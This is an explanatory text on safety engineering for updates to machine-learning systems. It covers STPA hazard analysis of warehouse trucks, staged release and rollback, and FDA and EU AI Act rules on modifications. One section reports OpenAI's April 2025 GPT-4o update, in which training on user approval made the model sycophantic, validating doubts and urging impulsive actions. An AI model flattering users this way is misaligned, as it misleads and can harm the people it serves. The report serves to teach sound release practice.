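| Roll back | Trucks keep a new model that misses people (H1) | Trucks with new cameras return to a model trained only on old ones (H1) | Trucks change models while moving and briefly have no detector (H1) | The rollback stops before it reaches every truck (H1) |
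| Retrain | The model stays the same after new cameras arrive (H1) | The data team retrains on wrongly labelled pictures (H1, H2) | The data team retrains before pictures from the new cameras arrive (H1) | Training stops before the model can recognise people who are crouching (H1) |

"Release" and "roll back" here mean commands to the whole fleet, which take time to carry out. For a single truck they would be momentary, so the last column would not apply.

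Each entry should describe the real circumstances, not what the controller believes about them. For example, the entry "The release manager releases an untested model because she thinks the cameras are unchanged" combines the unsafe command with one possible cause, so the analyst may overlook other causes.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them, but a team can still fail to think of a particular case. They also advise listing an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail.

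Withheld commands are easy to overlook because nothing happens at the time. Slides for a Google workshop, published by the computing association USENIX (2025), include a warm-up exercise on why a service would not be rolled back. In the warehouse, a rollback might not be ordered because nobody realises that the model is at fault, the only person who can order it is on holiday, or the old model does not work with the new cameras.

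### Step 4: from a new camera to a collision

The last step is to look for the causes of each unsafe command. One entry in the table is a camera replacement that shortens a truck's detection range.

Truck 7's camera breaks. The manufacturer has stopped making that model, so the contractor installs its successor, which has a wider lens. The wider lens fits more of the aisle into the same number of pixels, so people look smaller. A person 5 metres away now appears as small as a person 9 metres away did before, so the detector's reliable range drops from 9 metres to 5.

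The truck takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. From its top speed, it needs:

- 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres before the brakes engage
- 3² ÷ (2 × 1) = 4.5 metres to brake
- 6 metres in total

The truck had 3 metres to spare with the old camera, but with the new one its stopping distance is a metre too long. It has only 3.5 metres left when the brakes engage, so it hits a person standing in the aisle at √(3² − 2 × 1 × 3.5), or about 1.4 metres per second.

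Nobody notices the problem beforehand. The contractor sees a sharp, well-aimed picture and writes "camera replaced, working" on the job sheet, which the site operator files. The truck's log records only the people the detector finds, so if the detector misses someone at 8 metres and finds them at 5, the log shows an ordinary detection. At the end of the quarter, the data team receives truck 7's pictures mixed with those from 39 other trucks. The next model passes its tests on pictures from old cameras, and the release manager sends it to every truck.

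Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, use four kinds of scenario to search for causes. Applied to the release of models, they give:

- The release manager makes a bad decision, for example because her procedure asks only for an overall accuracy score.
- She gets wrong feedback or none, because the job sheet never leaves the site office.
- Her command does not arrive. She releases a corrected model, but truck 7 is charging with its radio off and keeps the old one.
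- The truck carries out the command incorrectly, by installing the new model but keeping the old threshold.

The last two can cause a collision even if the release manager decides correctly.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss also describe a real outage with a similar gap in feedback. Google uses a program to reduce the computing quota of services that seem to need less than they have. In 2021, the program received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene. But nobody received a message about the pending cut, so the wait was as useless as the contractor's job sheet in a filing cabinet, and a significant outage followed.

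### Safety constraints

The analyst turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller responsible, and uses the causal scenarios to add constraints on feedback. Truck 7's collision leads to four:

- The contractor must not return a truck to full speed after a camera change until someone has measured its detection range.
- The site operator must tell the data team and the release manager about every camera change before the truck returns to service.
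- The release manager must not install any model, new or old, on a truck unless the data team has tested that model with the truck's type of camera.
- A truck must not exceed the speed from which it can stop within its measured detection range.

Under the last constraint, truck 7 could keep working with its new camera at 2 metres per second. It would then need 1 metre to react and 2 metres to brake, leaving 2 metres to spare. At 2.7 metres per second, it would have almost nothing to spare.

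The first three constraints depend on people remembering to do something. Engineers can build the fourth into the truck, which could read the camera's type at startup and limit its speed if it does not recognise it. Leveson and Thomas call this a hedging action because it prepares for an assumption to fail. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, for example with a connector that fits only approved cameras.

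### A register of assumptions

The stopping calculation assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1 metre per second would cover 3.5 metres in the 3.5 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the truck would have to detect them at 9.5 metres, which is beyond the range of even the old camera. Reducing the top speed to 2.8 metres per second would cut the required distance to 8.6 metres. If the site keeps the higher speed, its safety depends on people standing still when a truck approaches, and someone has to check that they do.

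A register lists such assumptions so that people can find them when something changes. Srivastava's register, by comparison, tracks which test results a change invalidates.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reliably finds a person 9 metres away | Data team | Drive each truck towards a dummy every month | New camera, model, threshold or lighting |
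| The truck reacts within 0.5 seconds | Release manager | Read the truck's log after each release | New model or onboard computer |
| The truck slows by at least 1 metre per second every second | Site operator | Test the brakes weekly with a full load | Heavier pallets, new tyres or new floor coating |
| People stand still when a truck approaches | Site operator | Watch a sample of aisle video every month | New staff or a new aisle layout |
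| The data team knows every truck's camera type | Release manager | Compare the trucks' camera serial numbers with the team's list every week | New contractor or a new job-sheet system |

Leveson and Thomas also want each entry to specify what to do if the assumption fails. For the first row, the site operator might limit the truck to 2 metres per second the same day. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder for managers under pressure to explain away a warning. For the same reason, the owner may need to be independent of the people responsible for deliveries.

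Some assumptions are expected to hold only for a limited time. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, had to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Its designers expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and not to exceed it for 20 years. If this is written down, later engineers know when to check the assumption again.

Assumptions can also fail while no one is checking them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The safety arrangements relied on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS if it contradicted the controller. According to Leveson and Thomas, fewer than two controllers had been working at night for a while, and the airline involved had long failed to train its pilots this way. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible collision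 alert without his knowledge. If the maintenance procedure had required technicians to tell him, he could have adjusted.

A company can also overlook clear evidence that an assumption is false. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and two explosions involving it followed at the company's plants. Engineers still assumed it was inert when they designed a new plant, which later had a serious accident too. With a register, the company could have corrected the assumption after the first explosion, wherever its engineers relied on it.

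### What to repeat after a change

After a change, the analyst looks up which assumptions it voids and which constraints depend on them. How far back she has to go depends on what has changed:

- If the change adds a loss or hazard, she starts again at step 1. For example, the trucks begin to carry flammable solvents.
- If it adds or removes a controller, command or source of feedback, she starts at step 2. For example, the camera's manufacturer begins to update its software remotely.
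- If it changes the circumstances in which people give existing commands, she starts at step 3. For example, the warehouse adds a night shift, so a midnight rollback no longer finds the trucks parked.
- If it changes only how a part works, she repeats step 4 for the scenarios that involve that part. A new lens is an example.

She also repeats the later steps, but only for the affected part of the system. She can limit them this way only if the original analysis recorded which hazard each unsafe command could lead to and which scenarios could cause it.

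Some changes also need much more scrutiny than others. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) sorts the changes a system makes to itself into four types. It also treats the part of the system that makes the changes as a possible source of hazards, much as the warehouse analysis treats the contractor and the data team. The table adapts the four types to changes people make.

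| Type of change | Warehouse example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affect safety | New wording on the charging screen | Record the reason for this judgement |
| Uses an option already shown to be safe in all conditions | Identical replacement camera, correctly aligned | Confirm that it matches the approved option |
| Uses an option shown to be safe only in some conditions | Wide-lens camera, approved up to 2 metres per second | Confirm those conditions before the truck returns to service |
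| Uses an option that nobody could assess in advance | Retrained detector | Analyse and test it before use |

Putting a dangerous change in the first row would be the worst mistake, because nobody would look at it again. The recorded reason should therefore list everything that uses the changed part and explain why none of it affects braking, steering or detection.

### Two changes at once

Suppose the contractor now proposes a better camera for the whole fleet, with a detection range of 7 metres. The data team has also trained a more accurate model, but it takes half a second longer to process each picture. With this model, the truck travels 3 metres before braking instead of 1.5.

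| | Detection range | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original truck | 9 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| New camera only | 7 m | 6 m | 1 m |
| New model only | 9 m | 7.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Both | 7 m | 7.5 m | −0.5 m |

If each team tests its change on an original truck, both changes pass. Together they make the truck unable to stop in time.

This is an interaction hazard because each party was about to make the other's assumption false. The data team assumed a range of 9 metres, and the contractor assumed a delay of 0.5 seconds.

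One remedy is to make a single person responsible for the margin. The camera change would use 2 of the 3 metres and the model change 1.5, so that person could approve either but not both. Teams should also test each change with the other components as they will be when it is installed, including any changes already approved but not yet installed.

Subtraction alone is not enough, because the effects may interact. The new model might also recognise people less well through the new lens, which would reduce the range below 7 metres. Only a test of both together would show this. Five pending changes make ten pairs, so a team may have to limit joint tests to changes that affect the same assumption or constraint. The team would then miss any interaction that the register does not cover. Installing one change at a time and measuring the margin after each would be slower but safer.

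### A cross-check with HAZOP

STPA starts with commands, but HAZOP can start with anything that flows through a system, so an analyst can use HAZOP's guide words to look for causes not found by working from the table of commands. Qi and colleagues adapt some of these words to data in HILLS, their version of HAZOP for learned components. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting.

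Applied to the pictures that the trucks send to the data team, the guide words give:

- No: truck 7's upload fails.
- Less: the data team gets too few pictures from the new camera.
- More: one busy aisle supplies most of the pictures.
- Part of: the pictures arrive without the camera type.
- As well as: pictures from the contractor's workshop get mixed in.
- Other than: the pictures come from a different warehouse.
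- Late: the pictures arrive after training has started.

"Less" reveals a problem that the STPA analysis missed. If truck 7 is the only one with the new camera, it supplies about 2.5% of the pictures. Even if the data team knows about the camera, the retrained model may learn little from so few examples, and poor results on them would barely lower the average score. The analyst should add a constraint requiring the data team to report test results separately for each camera type.

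HAZOP would be a poor substitute for STPA here because it looks for departures from the intended design, and the contractor fitted a working camera, as ordered. Qi and colleagues' analysis of an underwater robot shows the same limitation. One of their remedies for missing camera data is a monitor that checks for blank images. Truck 7's sharp images would pass that check.

### What the analysis cannot provide

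STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that people are bad at predicting rare events, and that colleagues are less likely to challenge a number than a written judgement. They suggest ranking results by the severity of the loss instead, though they do not forbid adding probabilities.

This is a reasonable objection to invented numbers, but the site operator still has to decide what to fix first. Nearly every entry in the warehouse table leads to H1, so ranking by severity barely separates them. To choose between stopping truck 7 tonight and slowing it until Friday, the operator would want to know how often people step into the aisle within 6 metres of a truck. STPA would not provide that frequency, but the operator could estimate it from aisle video.

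The results also depend on the analysts. If they leave the contractor out of the control structure, the analysis will not reveal the missing message about the camera. Leveson and Thomas's method prompts analysts to ask questions, but they need to know the warehouse well enough to answer them.

### Evidence on what STPA finds and costs

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more than older methods and takes much less time and money. Much of the published support for STPA comes from people who developed or adopted it.

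*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration and others from NASA and foreign and international aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. The organisers also compared the results with safety problems that had arisen in operation and that neither group had known about.

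John Thomas, one of the two authors, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The conclusions rely heavily on surveys of the participants, and the evaluation did not apply STPA to a full certification project. A second team might find flaws that the first one missed, whatever method it used. A stronger test would have one new team use STPA and another use the standard methods, then compare their findings.

Google's experience gives some idea of how much work the analysis takes. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers spent five months working part-time on a pilot there. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Thomas also co-wrote Google's account of this pilot. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's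 most complex systems. They don't say how many of those scenarios would have led to an outage if left unfixed.

*STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026) attributes most of the outages that nobody is looking for to complex interactions between parts of a system. These outages concern computer services, not injuries, but the interaction between truck 7's new camera and its detector is similar.

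The main practical obstacle may be learning the method. Holthaus reports that engineers in a two-day class struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. Only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and most workshop participants did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend an expert facilitator, a role that typically requires years of experience leading large projects. A warehouse with one safety engineer would probably need outside help with its first analysis, and the engineer would have to learn enough from that analysis to keep the register up to date.

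## Tests, staged release and rollback

The warehouse analysis produced rules, such as a ban on installing a model on a truck if nobody has tested it with that truck's type of camera. To enforce rules like this, companies usually release a new version in stages and stop if something goes wrong. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence: tests on a fixed set of cases, a silent run on live data, release to a small share of users, and full release. The same sequence applies to new hardware.

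### Tests on a fixed set of cases

A regression test compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find anything that has got worse. It guards against updates that improve average performance but fail on cases the old version handled. Developers therefore need separate scores for safety-critical groups of cases, such as pedestrians on wet roads at dusk, and need to block the release if any group gets worse by more than a set amount.

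A test cannot detect a dangerous failure if the test set does not include the case where it occurs. Developers often add cases after an incident, so the set covers past faults better than new ones. The set also becomes outdated as equipment changes. If trucks get new cameras, for example, pictures from the old ones no longer represent what the detector receives. When the set has only a few cases of one kind, a real decline in performance on them can look like chance.

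### Silent running

In a silent run, or shadow deployment, the new version receives live data alongside the old one, but only the old one acts. This exposes the new version to conditions that the test set lacks, such as this week's weather, without putting anyone at risk. Google's mammography system ran this way in London, and the trial showed that its recall rates were too high.

A silent run, in which the new version runs alongside the old one but its outputs aren't used, can't show what would happen if the new version were in charge. If the new version would have braked when the old one did not, the rest of the recording shows a drive that would have gone differently under the new version. A silent run also can't show how drivers or nurses would respond to the new version's alarms.

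When the two versions disagree, someone also has to work out which is right. If they agree on 99.9% of a million pictures, people still have 1,000 disagreements to check, and those won't include pictures on which both versions make the same mistake.

### Release to a small share

A canary release puts the new version into real use, but only for a few users or vehicles. This limits the harm from a bad update and shows how people respond to the new version. The main weakness is that a small trial will probably miss a rare fault.

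Suppose the new version causes a dangerous event once in 100,000 trips, and the trial covers 10,000 trips. The chance that every trip passes without the event is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so the trial has only a 9.5% chance of revealing the fault. If the company then releases the version to a fleet that makes a million trips a month, it should expect ten such events in the first month. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300,000 trips to have a 95% chance of including at least one event.

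The company could instead count a more common warning sign, such as hard braking. If cars brake hard 100 times for every dangerous event, the trial should include about ten cases of hard braking. But the update may change that ratio. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, so hard braking could become rarer even if the update makes the car more dangerous.

A trial also tests a change only under the conditions present during the trial. Anthropic releases changes to small groups first, yet it missed the three faults that affected Claude in August 2025. One became much more common after a later server change, which a trial of the original change could not have included.

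### Automatic stop rules

A stop rule specifies in advance which results will end a trial, so that nobody has to notice the problem and argue for stopping. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe a system that sends 20% of cases to a retrained model and later all of them, while keeping the old model ready. The system returns to the old model in any of these situations:

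- The new model's accuracy falls behind the old one's by more than a set margin.
- The new model does worse than always giving the most common answer.
- The incoming data look corrupted.
- The correct answers, which the system needs for scoring, do not arrive in time.

To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also do better on the cases that only one of them gets right. If the new model alone is right on *a* cases and the old model alone is right on *b*, the system calculates (a − b)/√(a + b) and requires a result of at least 1. If *a* is 30 and *b* is 20, the result is about 1.4 and the new model passes. A model no better than the old one would still pass about 16% of the time. The formula also gives every case equal weight, so a new model that avoids 30 of the old one's false alarms can pass even if it misses 20 pedestrians the old one detected.

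A rule that stops an update whenever the new model often disagrees with the old one can be applied without knowing the correct answers, but it can block good updates. If the world has changed and the old model is now usually wrong, a good replacement should disagree with it. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore stop for disagreement only if the new model also gives the same answer to every input while the old model's answers still vary.

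The study tested the system on 13 streams of data, scoring it by correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties.

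The trial stage also delays good models. The researchers estimate that adapting to a change takes about 6,390 cases at the default settings, including 3,700 for the trial. However, the study treated all wrong predictions as equally serious, and a control meant to prevent a few catastrophic errors can look wasteful by that measure.

Evidence from real service is scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, release checks and similar controls. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic operation.

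### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company withdrew within days, although it had done well in tests and trials. The update, released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree with the user. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health, but reports no specific case of harm.

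The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

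The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, three days after completing the release, OpenAI began returning users to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. Training had rewarded the same preference, so more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. Running a trial for longer can reveal rare faults, but a company needs a different measure to find faults that its current ones don't cover.

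OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new tests should help catch the next sycophantic update, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Giving more weight to expert testers might help catch such faults, but might also delay some good updates. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how many good updates would be delayed.

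### Fixed thresholds for a sepsis model

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, automated the release decision itself. Their software is meant to help manufacturers of medical AI follow change plans approved in advance. They tried it on successive versions of a model that identifies sepsis from hospital records, scoring each version on the same 4,067 patients. The software applies these rules in order:

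1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have drifted.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the latest data or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have drifted.

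| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Real records from one hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | Approved each time |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Approved with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approved, with alarm |
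| 9 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approved |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and values | 0.428 | 0.999 | Rejected, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five assessments to produce particular outcomes, so these assessments test the software's logic, not whether it would catch real problems. No hospital used the model, and the researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative.

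The approval at assessment 8 is hard to reconcile with the rules. The approved version's sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, which should have sent it to clinicians for review. Version 7 went to review with a smaller drop of 0.021. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "deferral" connected with the alarm, which apparently suspends the comparison with the first version. If so, a worse model passed more easily because the incoming data were so abnormal.

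Version 9 illustrates the same weakness as the GPT-4o trial. It found more sepsis than the first version, but its false alarms rose from 67 to 144 per 1,000 patients without sepsis. The rules limit any fall in sensitivity to 0.015 but let specificity fall to 0.60, which would mean 400 false alarms per 1,000 such patients. A hospital might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases, but the rules do not require anyone to make that decision.

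In a second trial, the software assessed models that outline brain tumours. Each model's score measured how closely its outlines matched an expert's. The best version scored 0.742, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. The software rejected all five because it allowed no decline from the last approved version. With a tolerance of 0.019, it would have approved all five, because it would have compared each with the version before it. If it had compared them all with 0.742, using the same tolerance, only the first of the five would have passed.

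### Updates with a mathematical limit

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method sets limits on a model's parameters before an update. It finds a region of parameter values within which the model keeps a required accuracy on its old task. If later training moves the parameters outside this region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside.

Suppose a detector multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, and sounds an alarm if the result is above 1. Its two old test cases are a person with an input of 0.6 and a shadow with an input of 0.4. The detector gets both right if w is between about 1.67 and 2.5. If retraining on new data sets w to 3, the shadow scores 1.2 and causes a false alarm. The method moves w back to 2.5, where the shadow scores exactly 1 and the alarm does not sound.

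A real network has far too many combinations of parameter values to test one by one. The researchers therefore set lower and upper limits for each parameter and calculate a bound on how bad the output could be for any combination within those limits. The calculation is pessimistic, especially for deep networks, where it may allow almost no change to the early layers.

The guarantee covers average accuracy on data like the old task's, and it holds whatever data the developers use for the update. Because accuracy is measured on a sample of test cases, a margin of √(ln(1/β)/2N) is subtracted, where N is the number of cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and β at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the worst accuracy within the limits is 95% on those cases, the guaranteed accuracy is about 91%.

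An update can still fail dangerously while meeting a guarantee on average accuracy. The earlier pedestrian detector got 95% of its 10,000 test images right, so a guarantee of 92% would allow an update to fail on all 250 images of wet roads at dusk. Developers could calculate a separate guarantee for those images, but with only 250 of them the margin would be 7.7 points. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the model does its new task, and it may no longer hold once the old task's data drift.

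The tests were small. The researchers updated a whole network only in the test on handwritten digits, and that network had three layers. For colour photographs, they updated only the last layer of a larger network. For hate speech and product reviews, they trained a single layer on the fixed outputs of language models. The method has not yet been shown to work for a full pedestrian detector or language model.

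### When going back is dangerous

Rollback depends on the old version still working, but the system around it may have changed since it was last in use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that restoring a model may also require restoring its input definitions and data preparation steps, and recommends rolling back the whole configuration.

Suppose a hospital installs a new sepsis model and at the same time starts recording lactate in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A worrying level of 4 in the new units is about 36 in the old ones. If the hospital then goes back to the old model but keeps the new units, the model will treat 4 as a very low level and may fail to detect the patient's sepsis.

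New sensors cause a similar problem, as when the warehouse's trucks return to a model trained only on images from their old cameras. New habits do too, because nurses who have learned the new version's weaknesses may trust the old one in the wrong cases. A rollback also brings back every fault that the update had fixed.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes checking upgrades to robots and similar systems for four kinds of compatibility: interface, policy, behaviour and recovery. A team could run the same checks on an old version before restoring it. To detect tampered training data, Afdideh and colleagues suggest keeping earlier versions running silently after an update. This would also show whether an old version still works before a team needs to restore it.

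Rolling back the model does not repair a corrupted source of data, and an automatic system might immediately retrain on the same bad data. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after a rollback for corrupted data until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the pause is shorter and allows emergency retraining. A single fixed pause could be too short for a long fault in the data, or so long that it blocks retraining when conditions really change. The evidence for separate pauses is mixed. They made no difference on the data stream chosen in advance to test them, but helped on one that the researchers added later.

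### Freezing or updating

Whether freezing a model is safer than updating it depends on how fast conditions change and how much harm a bad update does before someone stops it.

Suppose drift adds two dangerous failures to a fleet's monthly rate for every month since the last update. After T months without an update, drift has caused T² extra failures, an average of T per month. An update removes the effect of drift, but has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes 360 failures before the company rolls the update back. Each update therefore causes 36 failures on average, or 36/T per month if updates are T months apart.

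| Time between updates | Failures per month from drift | Failures per month from updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 24 months | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 |

In this example, updating every six months is safest, and monthly updates are worse than one every two years. Better release controls shorten the safest interval. If a stop rule ends a bad update after 90 failures instead of 360, the average number of failures caused by each update falls to nine. Updating every three months is then safest, and total failures fall from 12 a month to six.

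Freezing a model is safer if the system will soon be retired. Over six months, a frozen model causes 36 extra failures, compared with 54 if it is updated once halfway through. Over 12 months, the totals are 144 if frozen and 108 with one update halfway through. The totals are equal at about eight and a half months. A model in a sealed factory cell with no drift should stay frozen as long as those conditions hold.

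Updating is easier to justify after a sudden change. If a new camera immediately adds 50 failures a month, an update that fixes the problem but causes an average of 36 failures will have prevented as many as it caused in about three weeks.

The calculation assumes that the company finds every bad update. A rare fault missed in a small trial could keep causing failures until a later update happens to remove it, and accounting for such faults would weaken the case for frequent updates. The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally harmful and that someone measures the drift, so even a frozen model needs monitoring.

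A company can also keep the old model but restrict its use while it tests a new one. For example, the warehouse could make truck 7 drive more slowly.

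## When the law treats a change as a new system

A company may need legal permission to release a new version even after it has passed every test. Requiring approval for each change can delay a repair for months while the fault stays in service. But if the law requires approval only once, the software in use soon differs from the version that was approved. A fleet that gets new software every six weeks, for example, is eight versions past the approved one within a year. Regulators therefore separate the changes a company may make on its own from those that make a system legally new, but they differ on which changes belong in each group.

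### Older tests of equivalence

One way regulators have long assessed a new system is by comparing it with one they have already accepted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. Afdideh and colleagues describe this as showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

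The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Small losses in safety can then add up along the chain, even if each device is about as safe as the one before.

French railway law applies a similar test to changes. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a changed system must be "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as safe as before. "Globally" refers to the whole system, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. The pedestrian detector that fixed 300 cases and broke 200 could pass this test if the new errors were no more harmful than the old ones.

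Littlewood and colleagues found no formal definition of "no worse" for either test. It is therefore unclear how sure a regulator must be that a changed system is no worse, even though a little doubt can greatly raise the worst-case failure rate.

### US change plans for medical devices

After the FDA clears a medical device, the manufacturer must apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. A model that needs regular retraining could require a new application each time. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the FDA can review them in advance.

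The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for AI devices, recommends that the plan have three parts. The examples below are invented and concern a mammography product.

- A description of the planned modifications. The company will set a separate decision threshold for each new software version of the X-ray machines it supports.
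- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. The company will test each threshold on 10,000 examinations, and release it only if sensitivity is at least 85% and the recall rate at most 10%.
- An assessment of their impact. A clinic with machines on two software versions could apply the wrong threshold, so the product will read the version from each image's header.

The company must set the pass marks before it sees the results. The FDA Group, a consultancy, adds that the protocol should cover how the company will inform and train users, and how it will monitor the device after the change. These steps could help a radiologist who has learned the old version's weaknesses.

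The FDA reviews a company's plan for changing a device as part of the application to sell it, and the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. The company can then make each planned change without another application, as long as it follows the plan's protocol.

A plan can't cover every change. The law firm King & Spalding quotes an FDA draft for devices in general, which limits a plan to "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The FDA Group's summary appears to treat plans as unsuitable for new patient populations, most changes that may need new clinical data, and fixes for safety problems or recalls. If so, a plan helps least with an urgent repair that nobody foresaw. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

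The guidance is not binding, and Afdideh and colleagues complain that it leaves the hardest choices to manufacturers. It does not specify which measurements should trigger an update or rollback, or what level of performance is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow it while setting very different performance thresholds, subject to what the FDA's reviewers accept.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

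The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements.

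A substantial modification makes the system legally new and requires a new assessment. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines it as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

An accompanying explanation, the European Commission's *Recital 128*, covers more changes than the definition does because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance. If a company retrains a detector and does not yet know how well it works at dusk, the recital suggests that this uncertainty is enough to require a new assessment. Under the definition, the company could argue that it needs one only if the change has affected compliance. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles.

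The Act also has an exemption for systems that keep learning in service. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. A company that retrains by hand every quarter may not qualify for this exemption, but it can rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the main definition.

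*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes cases where it is unclear whether the law would treat a change as a new system. In one, an employer retrains recruitment software on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts between demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. Lowering the threshold on a hospital's sepsis alarm would raise the same question.

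CERRE also points out that a provider can choose how broadly to describe future changes in its first assessment. A broader description means fewer changes count as unforeseen. In its draft, the FDA asks for a few specific changes to prevent this, but the Act's definition sets no such limit.

The Act also complicates staged release, because it exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions. According to CERRE, a trial of an updated version inside a service already on sale could count either as development or as use of the modified system. If it counts as use and the change is substantial, the company needs a new assessment before the canary release meant to test whether the update is safe. The Act offers a separate route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a test plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed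 consent of the people involved.

CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer that needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. To skip those tests, the company has to know which aspects are unaffected, which is difficult after retraining.

### When the EU rules start

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. In June, the Commission was still preparing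 its guidelines on substantial modification.

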